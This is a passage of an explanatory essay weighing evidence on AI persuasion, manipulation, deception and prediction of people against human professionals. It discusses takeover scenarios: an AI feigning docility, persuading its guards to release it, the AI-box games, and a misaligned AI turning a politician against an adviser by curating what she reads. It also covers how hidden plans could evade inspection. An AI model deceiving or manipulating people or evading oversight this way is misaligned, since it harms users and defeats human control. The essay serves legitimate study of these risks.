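# Can AI predict, manipulate and deceive people better than professional persuaders?

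## What is claimed, and what the words mean

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most of the systems used for this are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation, argue a case and answer objections. Researchers have begun to test them against experienced human persuaders, including salespeople, debaters and canvassers who go door to door asking for money or votes.

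Some of the interest is commercial and political, and the rest comes from arguments about catastrophic risk. Several of these arguments suppose a future system that can predict how people will react, influence what they do, and hide its goals. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a well-known version. In its takeover scenario, a system far more intelligent than any human begins a phase of "covert preparation", pretending to be cooperative and docile while it gathers resources. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade the people guarding it to connect it to the internet. Later it may recruit human collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands". The system stops hiding once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

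That story involves several abilities. Persuading a guard takes influence, and probably a good prediction of what that particular guard will respond to. Posing as docile takes a different ability, because the system has to keep deceiving the engineers who inspect it.

### The terms, and a seller with a commission

Suppose a shop stocks two similar laptops, and the maker of the more expensive one pays the shop assistant £40 for each one she sells. A customer asks her which he should buy.

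*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. If the assistant mentions her commission, shows that the more expensive laptop runs longer on a charge, and the customer buys it for that reason, she has persuaded him and done nothing wrong. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by exploiting a weakness or hiding a relevant fact. If she says the same true things about the battery but doesn't mention the commission, and he takes her for a neutral adviser, she has manipulated him. *Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief to get a result. She deceives him if she says that the cheaper model tends to fail within a year, knowing that it does not. *Concealment of intent* is keeping the other person from learning what the speaker is trying to achieve. She might show the cheaper laptop first,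 praise it mildly, and leave him to "discover" the other one.

Predicting what people will do, persuading them, deceiving them and hiding a motive from them are different things, and a person can do one without another. A used-car dealer who winds back a mileage counter deceives his customers, though they all know he wants to sell the car. A sales assistant can keep her commission secret and still sell nothing. A market researcher may know which customers would pay more but be unable to persuade any of them to do so.

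An AI system could also take a hidden commission. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, it would be "probably catastrophic" for the user's relationship with it. He thought a flat fee on whichever hotel ChatGPT ranked best on merit would probably be acceptable.

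Scholars draw the boundaries between persuasion, manipulation and deception differently. In the research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion, in contrast to rational persuasion by open argument. They concede that there may be no clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion. The selective use of true facts, for example, is hard to classify. It helps to keep the three terms apart when comparing experiments, because an experiment that measures one usually doesn't measure the others.

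Intent is a harder problem, because people ordinarily say that a person deceives only if she means to, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) avoids this dispute by defining both terms by their effect on the listener. In its definition, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. The laptop sales talk was therefore manipulative if the customer would not have picked the more expensive machine after hearing about the commission and spending an evening comparing the two. It doesn't matter what the assistant, or the chatbot that replaced her, intended. A speaker can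 also meet either definition without saying anything false. Tarsney's example is a car maker that advertises a safety award and omits that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.

If a definition of deception ignores intent, it also covers plain errors, such as a chatbot misstating battery life at random, because these mislead customers too. Jones and Bergen reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers but selectively gives false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. An experimenter can check for this without settling what the machine believes. A chatbot that gets the battery life wrong for both laptops is unreliable, but one that gets it wrong only when one manufacturer is paying is doing something closer to lying.

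### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that gaining power by talking takes more skill than the best human professionals have, and that advanced systems will have that skill. The weak version is that ordinary professional skill is enough if the system also has many copies, speed, patience and access to the right people. Experimental results therefore mean different things under the two versions. A chatbot that only equals a good fundraiser is well short of the skill the strong version requires, but it already has most of what it needs under the weak version.

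Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to a system seeking control. One is "social manipulation", which covers psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric, and could be used to recruit human supporters or persuade states to adopt a course of action. A system has this superpower if its skill is high compared with that of other agents, such as its strategic rivals and the people it is trying to influence, so the standard is lower when those agents are less skilled. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* describes a stricter test, under which a superpower must exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, but Bostrom states that test only for self-improvement, technology research and economic productivity.

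Greater intelligence may not bring that much influence. The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if the better comparison is an elephant and a mouse. Applied to persuasion, the objection would be that the listener limits what an argument can achieve, so past some point a cleverer argument may not move a stubborn person any further.

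### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, kept meeting people who said that no combination of words could make them release a confined AI, so he tried to answer them with a role-play. In the game that Yudkowsky (2002) describes, two people type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper, who alone can release it. If the AI is still confined at the end, its player pays the gatekeeper a small sum. The AI player may lie within the fiction but may not offer anything of value in the real world, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including flat refusal, but must keep talking.

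Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20, and won both times. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports that he played three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. His only hint about his method was that there was "no super-clever special trick".

Nobody outside the games can learn much more, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that any sceptic could read a transcript and claim that the same arguments would not have worked on him. But the rule also prevents anyone from finding out whether argument, sympathy or fatigue persuaded the opponents. Five games with one persuader would be weak evidence even with transcripts, and the opponents differed. The first two had said that they could not imagine being persuaded, while the later ones seemed to Yudkowsky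 merely curious and had real money at stake. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Another player, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports two wins and gives advice that sounds more like ordinary salesmanship than mind control. The player says that a script makes winning easier, and warns people against playing with friends, since a friend knows which arguments to tailor.

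The modest conclusion that remains is that some people who felt sure they could not be persuaded were wrong. Yudkowsky had framed the dispute around a stronger claim, about a "transhuman" mind, but the persuader who won was human, so the games suggest at most that human skill is sometimes enough. The games also left out most of what would make a real gatekeeper hesitate, because there was no AI that could escape.

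### Superhuman persuasion, or professional persuasion in bulk

Altman made the strong version of the claim as a forecast. In a social media post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post gives no date for the arrival of such a system and no test for recognising one. It predicts only that superhuman persuasion will come before superhuman general intelligence, and there is a case for the reverse order. Persuading others has helped humans to survive and reproduce for as long as they have had language, so natural selection has presumably acted on that skill far more strongly than on mathematics. Persuasion is also slower to train, because a change of heart may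 take weeks to show, while a proof can be checked quickly. Neither argument is decisive. Two years later, according to the summary of his interview on Conversations with Tyler, Altman was more troubled by accidental AI persuasion than by an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion can happen without a plan or concealment if a great many people listen to the same adviser.

Bostrom's book also has the plainest statement of the weak version, in a scenario taken from Yudkowsky. A superintelligence works out how to build tiny machines from custom proteins, orders the necessary DNA by email, and finds one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into mixing the vials. Bostrom remarks that the skills for this last step are "on display every day all over the world". The system would probably need only one such accomplice, and recruiting them would take no unusual skill, but only because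 the system has superhuman ability in biochemistry. The scenario therefore shows that a takeover need not depend on brilliant persuasion, but not that a system with average abilities in everything could manage one.

Other writers attribute the advantage to volume. Jones and Bergen point out that the speed and low cost of machine-written text could matter regardless of how persuasive each message is, and that a language model doesn't face the social or reputational consequences that discourage people from lying. Tarsney adds that societies tolerate mild deception partly because humans are roughly equal in intelligence, which limits how far one person can exploit another with selected truths. That limit doesn't apply to a system that addresses millions of people individually. Jones and Bergen also record the reply that whole professions have already spent decades refining persuasion, and that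 machine-made messages on both sides of a question may cancel out. Tarsney doubts that they will reliably do so, since one political party might get a better system a few months before its opponent.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay about systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended, treats access as the most important factor in persuasion. It says such persuasion would not resemble a salesman pressing a reluctant customer. Its central example is a busy politician whose AI has been right many times, including once when she overruled it and her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI leads her to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her. A staff member's remark, a think-tank report and many emails from constituents all seem to confirm this, and all trace back in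 part to AI. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest available.

No step in this story requires unusual eloquence. The politician believes the AI because believing it has helped her before, and because it selects what she reads. According to the essay, people might accept something slightly outside the range of current opinion, but nobody will come to think that 1 + 1 = 3. The essay also states its strong assumptions, which are that the systems outperform humans at every remote job, that they may collude, and that nobody has taken precautions such as keeping separate copies from sharing a memory or having rival systems check one another. But this kind of trust depends on a long record of honest usefulness, so the system must lie rarely, and if one lie is exposed, it could lose the position that made the lie work. Altman's remark about the hotels relies on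 the same point.

A middle version of the claim requires skill only slightly above the human range. The system is likeable more than brilliant. Several capable people become attached to it, and it brings them together to do things for it that they would never have organised alone, such as winning over a politician who distrusts computers or discrediting someone who wants it switched off. Human leaders have gathered followers in much the same way, and some have taken over countries. Critics usually object that societies, unlike software, notice new tricks and adapt. Societies have not always adapted in time to prevent seizures of power, but those seizures also depended on wars and crises that charm could not have brought about.

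### A scale of persuasive ability

"Superhuman" and "professional" need reference points. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, offers four tiers, which Linch calls crude.

| Tier | Linch's examples | Bearing on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Median human | None given | Too low for either version, except against very easy targets |
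| Median professional, at their own job | Salespeople making sales, marketers marketing, diplomats negotiating | Enough for the weak version, if copies, speed, patience and access come with it |
| Peak human | Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk | More than the weak version needs, still short of the strong one |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than all of these in several important dimensions | What the strong version requires |

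Linch places current AI systems between the median human and the median professional. He uses "persuasion" very broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies as well as winning an argument, and a narrower definition could change the placing. The professional tier refers to professionals "at their own job". A diplomat may be a poor door-to-door fundraiser, and a language model can be at one tier for written debate and another for negotiation. The professional tier is also lower than it sounds, because professionals usually have little effect on people.

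### Measuring a persuasive effect

People change their minds for many reasons, including being asked the same question twice. Researchers therefore compare people who talked with the persuader to a control group of similar people, randomly assigned, who had no such conversation or talked about something unrelated.

Take an invented experiment on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Everyone marks their support on a scale from 0 to 100, talks for ten minutes, and marks it again. Five hundred people talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, and their average rises from 48 to 57. Another five hundred chat with it about holidays, and theirs rises from 48 to 50. The effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group:

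(57 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points.

Comparing the chatbot with a professional requires a third group. Suppose five hundred people talk with a paid canvasser and their average score goes from 48 to 54. The canvasser's effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points. The chatbot's effect of 7 points is then "75% more persuasive", or three points better on a hundred-point scale. Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the difference sound much larger.

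If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone gives the difference between two groups of this size a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The chatbot's effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 9.5 points, and its lead over the canvasser anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5. An average effect of seven points can mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in ten shifted by seventy points.

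Behaviour is a stricter test than stated belief, because moving a marker on a screen has no consequences for the person moving it. Linch notes that studies before mid-2026 typically recorded stated beliefs and left out behaviour and long-run preferences. An effect on behaviour is also even simpler to calculate. If 30% of the laptop customers buy the more expensive model unprompted, and 42% do so after talking to the assistant, her effect is 12 percentage points.

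None of these figures measures prediction, deception or concealment. To measure prediction, an experimenter would have the sales assistant write down what each customer will buy before she speaks to him, then count how often she is right. To measure deception, the experimenter would count how many more customers leave believing something false than would have without her. To measure concealment, the experimenter would ask customers afterwards whether she stood to gain from the sale, and ask the same of customers whose assistant earned no commission, since some people suspect every seller.

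## What salespeople, advertisers and canvassers achieve

Some of the best measurements of professional persuasion come from politics, where researchers can randomly choose who receives a campaign's message. Business advertising is harder to measure, and selling in person is harder still. In most well-measured cases, the professionals had very little effect on people.

### Advertisements

In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 professionally made advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched one or two campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a placebo, and then answered a short survey. Across 59 experiments and 34,000 people, the average advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.049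 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. People answered straight after watching, which should have made the effects look larger. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found a small effect when they ran advertisements in a real election, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and compared the vote in different precincts.

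A small average could hide large effects that cancel out, if an advertisement wins over some viewers and repels others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for this and found little sign of it. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and attacks worked about as well as praise. Some single weeks showed larger effects, but samples of this size produce such swings by chance. The largest gain in any week was 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to the paper's *Errata*, which correct eight figures without changing a conclusion. If journals had published only the statistically significant results for favourability, readers would have seen four sizeable effects, three of them in the wrong direction, and might have invented theories to explain them.

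The advertisements may still differ somewhat in effectiveness. Coppock and colleagues put the standard deviation of the effect on voting intentions at 2 points across experiments, so a campaign that could identify its best advertisement beforehand would achieve more than the average effect. Campaigns now run experiments to find their best advertisements, instead of relying only on their consultants' forecasts. Hewitt et al. (2024) describe an archive of randomised tests from the company Swayable. The archive covers candidates in every Senate race that analysts rated a toss-up before the 2020 and 2022 elections.

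Sales are a stricter test of persuasion than survey answers, because customers spend their own money. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods. The median elasticity was 0.014, meaning that a 1% increase in advertising raised present and future sales by 0.014%. The mean was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the median, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more.

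The economists used chance variation in when and where commercials ran, rather than a randomised experiment, to separate the effect of advertising from seasonal and local demand. Advertisers buy most airtime in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week and city in which a commercial runs is partly accidental. For comparison, the economists cite randomised tests on 141 brands in the 1980s, which gave an average of 0.05 for established products. That is higher than their own estimate, but doubling the advertising would still add only about 3.5% to sales. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported averages above 0.15, possibly because researchers are more likely to publish large effects.

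Shapiro and colleagues calculate that for more than 80% of the brands, the last dollars spent on advertising in a given week lost money. Their explanations include managers who fear for their careers if someone shows that the advertising loses money, and managers who have seen bad estimates of its effect. American companies spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019, so a large and well-paid profession can evidently persist without knowing how well it persuades. The brands are familiar groceries and household goods, though, and shoppers may learn more from an advertisement for something they have never heard of.

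### Conversations on the doorstep

A canvasser can answer objections, which a commercial can't. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine studies of their own with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months of a general election changes the vote of about one person in 800. The most optimistic reading of those experiments was one in 175.

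| Contest and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, any contact in the last two months, earlier studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, doorstep or phone contact in the last two months, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, contact more than two months before, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
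| The same kind of early contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The canvassers' skill doesn't easily explain these differences. Working America raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary in Philadelphia. In August 2016 it persuaded some Ohio voters to back the Democratic candidate for the Senate, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that canvassers have more influence when voters have less else to go on. In a general election, most people can use the party label to decide how to vote, and by the last weeks they have heard the arguments they care to remember. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure often has no party label.

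One kind of conversation has done much better. In Miami, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers who tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers said which organisation they came from, asked for the voter's opinion and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked the voter to recall being judged for being different, and suggested that transgender people face something similar. The conversation took about ten minutes. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead.

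The researchers then sent online surveys, presented as unrelated to the visit, to the 501 people who had come to the door. Those who had talked about prejudice rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale of warmth towards a group, than those who had not, and the difference was still present after three months. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points on average between 1998 and 2012. The researchers also showed both groups an attack advertisement against a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and the advertisement's effect had faded by the next survey.

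These results call for some caution. The researchers invited 68,378 voters to take a survey and only 1,825 did, so the sample consists of unusually cooperative people. Two rounds of the survey showed no effect on support for the law, and one appeared only after the researchers added a definition of the word "transgender". Warmth towards a group also doesn't necessarily translate into votes. Further field experiments support the general approach. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separately tested storytelling techniques that earlier canvassers had used together. They found support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences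 of someone from the other group.

The Miami canvassers were open about their purpose and presented the opposing view, so they achieved this large effect without obvious manipulation. The effect didn't depend on rare talent either, since Broockman and Kalla report that both first-time and experienced canvassers were effective.

### What a sales record measures

Sales managers usually judge their staff by conversion rate, the share of customers who buy. This rate overstates their persuasive effect because it includes customers who would have bought anyway. The laptop assistant's conversion rate was 42%, but her effect was 12 points. Suppose a colleague serves business customers, of whom 55% arrive intending to buy the expensive model and 60% leave with it. His conversion rate is higher than hers, but his effect is only 5 points.

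The commission exaggerates his contribution further. At £40 a sale, the manufacturer pays him £2,400 for every 100 customers and gets five extra sales, which is £480 per extra sale. It pays her £1,680 for twelve, or £140 each. If the shop promotes whoever sells the most, it will promote him. Advertising figures can mislead in the same way, because firms may advertise most where people already like the product, as Shapiro and colleagues note.

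Sellers' results also differ because of luck. Suppose ten assistants have identical skill and identical customers, and each has a 42% chance of selling any given customer an expensive laptop. After 100 customers each, the best assistant would typically have sold about 50 and the worst about 34. A manager who saw those totals could easily conclude that the top seller was unusually talented.

Some salespeople bring in several times their company's average, and some of them are surely more skilled. But their sales also depend on territory, product, luck and the quality of their leads. To isolate skill, a company would have to assign customers to sellers at random, leave some customers with no seller, and repeat this for long enough to average out the luck. Sceptics about extraordinary persuasion say that, above a fairly low threshold of skill, sellers succeed mainly by finding the right customers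 and approaching a lot of them. That is plausible, but ordinary sales records aren't enough to test it.

Professional persuaders don't necessarily have large effects, which matters when comparing them with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) therefore gave its best human persuaders large cash incentives and time to prepare.

### How well people detect lies

Hiding something from a stranger during one conversation seems easy. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

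Professional experience made little difference to how well people detected lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives an accuracy of 54.5% for people with relevant experience, such as police officers and judges, and 53.3% for novices. In a later analysis of individual scores, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best performers scored about 75%, no better than the luckiest guessers would have done.

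In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, a test of 123 people, some liars were consistently easier to catch than others, but hardly anyone was consistently better at catching them. Statistical reliability was 0.94 for how detectable a given liar was and only 0.15 for how good a given judge was. The judges may have had few useful clues. *Deceptively simple* recounts a review of 158 possible signs of lying, in which even the signs that had some link to lying, such as a change in vocal pitch, were too weak to be of much use. People also go by general impressions, and according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), they strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, which would favour any liar who sounds fluent and well informed.

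The 54% figure may not be a fixed human limit. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people register lies indirectly, such as through bodily reactions, and become consciously suspicious when being fooled would harm them more than showing distrust. Accusing someone of lying is rude, and in most laboratory studies being fooled has no consequences. If this argument is right, someone guarding a valuable secret should detect lies better than a student watching a video.

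The experiments also usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths, a feature that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines. Ordinary conversation probably contains far fewer lies, which makes suspicion less useful. If 50 of 1,000 statements were lies, a listener who matched Bond and DePaulo's averages would correctly suspect about 24 of the lies, but would also suspect about 370 of the true statements. Only 6% of the suspicions would be justified.

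### A lie that has to last

Bond and DePaulo included only studies of brief encounters, with no special aids, in which the liar and the judge were strangers. Their result therefore applies to a sales talk or a single phone call. It doesn't show whether someone could keep up a false story for six months in front of colleagues who check it.

More conversation alone may not help people detect lies. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers questioned suspects in a first or a second interview. They recognised 71% of the innocent suspects but only 40% of the guilty ones, with no significant difference between the two interviews. But *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* points out that police and jurors can also compare a person's claims with evidence from outside the conversation, such as documents, phone taps,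 camera footage and location records.

Suppose a lie has to survive one such check every week, and each check has a 2% chance of exposing it. If the checks are independent, the lie has about a 59% chance of lasting 26 weeks (0.98^26). To raise that to 90%, the liar would have to reduce the weekly risk to about 0.4%. Keeping a straight face does little to reduce this risk. The liar needs to remember every earlier version of the story and foresee which records other people will consult, and may need to alter some of those records.

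A liar can reduce the risk of being caught by making fewer claims that anyone could check. Someone hiding an intention, unlike someone lying about a fact, may not need to make any false claim that can be checked. The shop assistant with the secret commission can answer questions about batteries accurately for years, and a customer who checks every answer won't discover the commission unless he sees her payslip. But a hidden plan that requires action leaves traces, such as payments, messages and missing stock. The system in Bostrom's takeover scenario would have to hide such traces from engineers who can inspect its records. The 54% figure is not evidence that this would be easy.

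### The low ceiling, and what a small edge is worth

The weak results for advertising and canvassing fit a more general argument that there is a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a stronger player wins repeatedly and skill can grow far beyond the average. Persuaders deal with people who have moods, loyalties and other sources of information, and who often resist when they notice someone pushing them. Famous politicians tend to rise once or twice, in circumstances that suit them, and few have repeated their success in a very different setting. If success depends this much on chance and timing, extra intelligence would soon stop helping.

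The experiments support part of this, showing that ordinary professional messages have little effect, especially on people who have already heard both sides. But a ceiling would also have to apply to messages that nobody has tried yet, and Kalla and Broockman say that campaigns may develop better ones. The Miami conversations are an example of a better method, since most earlier brief attempts in that field had failed or their effects had worn off. The near-zero results also come from general elections, where party loyalty strongly influences votes, while a purchasing manager choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers has no such loyalty.

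Coppock says in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale news release, that effects as small as those he found could still decide a close election. If campaigns change one vote for every 800 people they contact, contacting a million people would change 1,250 votes. That matters only if the margin is very narrow, and the opposing campaign is usually contacting people too.

Repetition matters more when a single success is enough. If a persuader asks ten people for a favour that any of them could grant, and has a 10% chance with each, the chance that at least one agrees is 65%. A more skilful persuader with a 13% chance each time would reach 75%, but asking ten more people would raise the original persuader's chance to 88%. This calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent, for example if the first person to refuse warns the others. It also doesn't apply when the persuader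 needs one particular minister or executive to agree. Experiments on thousands of voters measure averages, so an effect of one point is weak evidence of whether a persuader who has studied one person for months could change that person's mind.

Choosing the right people to approach can also make an ordinary persuader more effective. In a briefing for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced an estimated 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. In their research article they are more cautious, because the estimates for the targeted canvassing came from a weaker design than a randomised experiment and could be due to chance. If the gain was real, the canvassers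 achieved it by talking to more receptive voters, without becoming more eloquent.

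## Predicting how people answer, choose and respond

Working America tried to get more votes from each conversation by working out which voters to approach, which requires prediction. Some predictions about people are much harder than others. The manager of the laptop shop may want to predict a group average, such as the share of next month's customers who will buy the expensive model. Predicting what the man walking in will buy is harder, because individuals vary more than averages do. It is usually harder still to predict the effect of an intervention, such as how many more customers would buy if the assistant talked about battery life first.

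Manipulation depends on predicting how an intervention will change what people do. A program that could identify, without a mistake, the 30% of customers who would buy the expensive laptop unprompted would be of little use to the assistant, because her 12 points come entirely from other customers. A persuader needs to know a message's average effect to influence a crowd, but needs to know how a specific person would react to particular words to influence one guard or one minister. Nobody can check a prediction about one person directly, because the same person cannot both hear the words and not hear them.

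### Group averages

Language models are fairly good at predicting averages, at least on subjects that people write about a lot. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a test in which three researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, write two personality questionnaires. One drew on the standard psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 also estimated the average answer to each question before 600 people filled the questionnaires in. The correlation between estimates and real averages was 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

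Differences between groups are harder to predict, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures how often a system gets the direction of such a difference right. A prediction of no difference counts as half right, so always predicting no difference would score 50%. The paper's own specialised system, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 84.3%. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's 2026 models, scored 82.9% and 80.9%. But a conventional statistical model that used only demographic information scored 76.8%, so most of this accuracy is possible without a language model. The Claude models did better than the paper's system on new questions, where they assigned only 3 or 4 answers in every 100 to the wrong option.

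### One person at a time

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed attempt to simulate particular people. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The same people then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, along with a personality test and some games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. In the 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one person at a time and answered in that person's place. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

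| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
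| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics was barely more useful for predicting their answers than assuming everyone would give the most common one. The interview and survey helped much more, and together they closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. An earlier version of the study became well known for reporting that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own retest, a figure that *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* repeats. That ratio makes the simulations look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on it (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

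The extra information didn't improve predictions in the games, in which participants decided how much money to share with or entrust to someone else. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.21 for people's own second attempt. The simulated players' choices were also closer than real people's to the choice that earns the most money. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to exploit people, because it concerns what people do when money is involved.

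Simulations do worse when the questions are less like those the person has already answered. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built "digital twins", simulations of specific people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave the same people 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. Most of the results are for twins run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Accuracy here means 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

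| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation between twins and people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly above the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. Correlation improves more, because it is higher when predictions put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model using demographics may predict 3 for both, while a twin may predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twin's predictions show which person feels less in control.

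Twin systems are also weak at ranking people. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that a twin system would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. That is nearly useless to a persuader who has to deal with one particular person, but more useful to one who can choose whom to approach. If they picked the tenth of the population with the highest predicted scores, that group's actual scores would average about a third of a standard deviation above the population mean. This assumes that the system predicts the quality the persuader wants, such as gullibility, rather than just an opinion.

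Peng and colleagues also tried the newer GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation in any configuration was still 0.232, with GPT-4.1. The twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes and gave too many correct answers. They also reproduced the "default effect", people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. This suggests that their answers came partly from psychology literature in the models' training data.

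The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. According to Peng and colleagues, the interview study calculated its much higher correlation by comparing answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting the same answers for everyone, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. Peng and colleagues compared people with each other on the same question, as a seller does when deciding which customer to approach. Neither table includes a skilled human's guesses about the same people as a benchmark, so the results don't show whether an experienced salesperson would do better.

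### Centaur, and playing out a choice

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a single model meant to predict human behaviour across many kinds of task. Earlier theories each covered one kind, such as choices between gambles. To make Centaur, the researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released Meta model, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. It predicted choices in its test data well, and the researchers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

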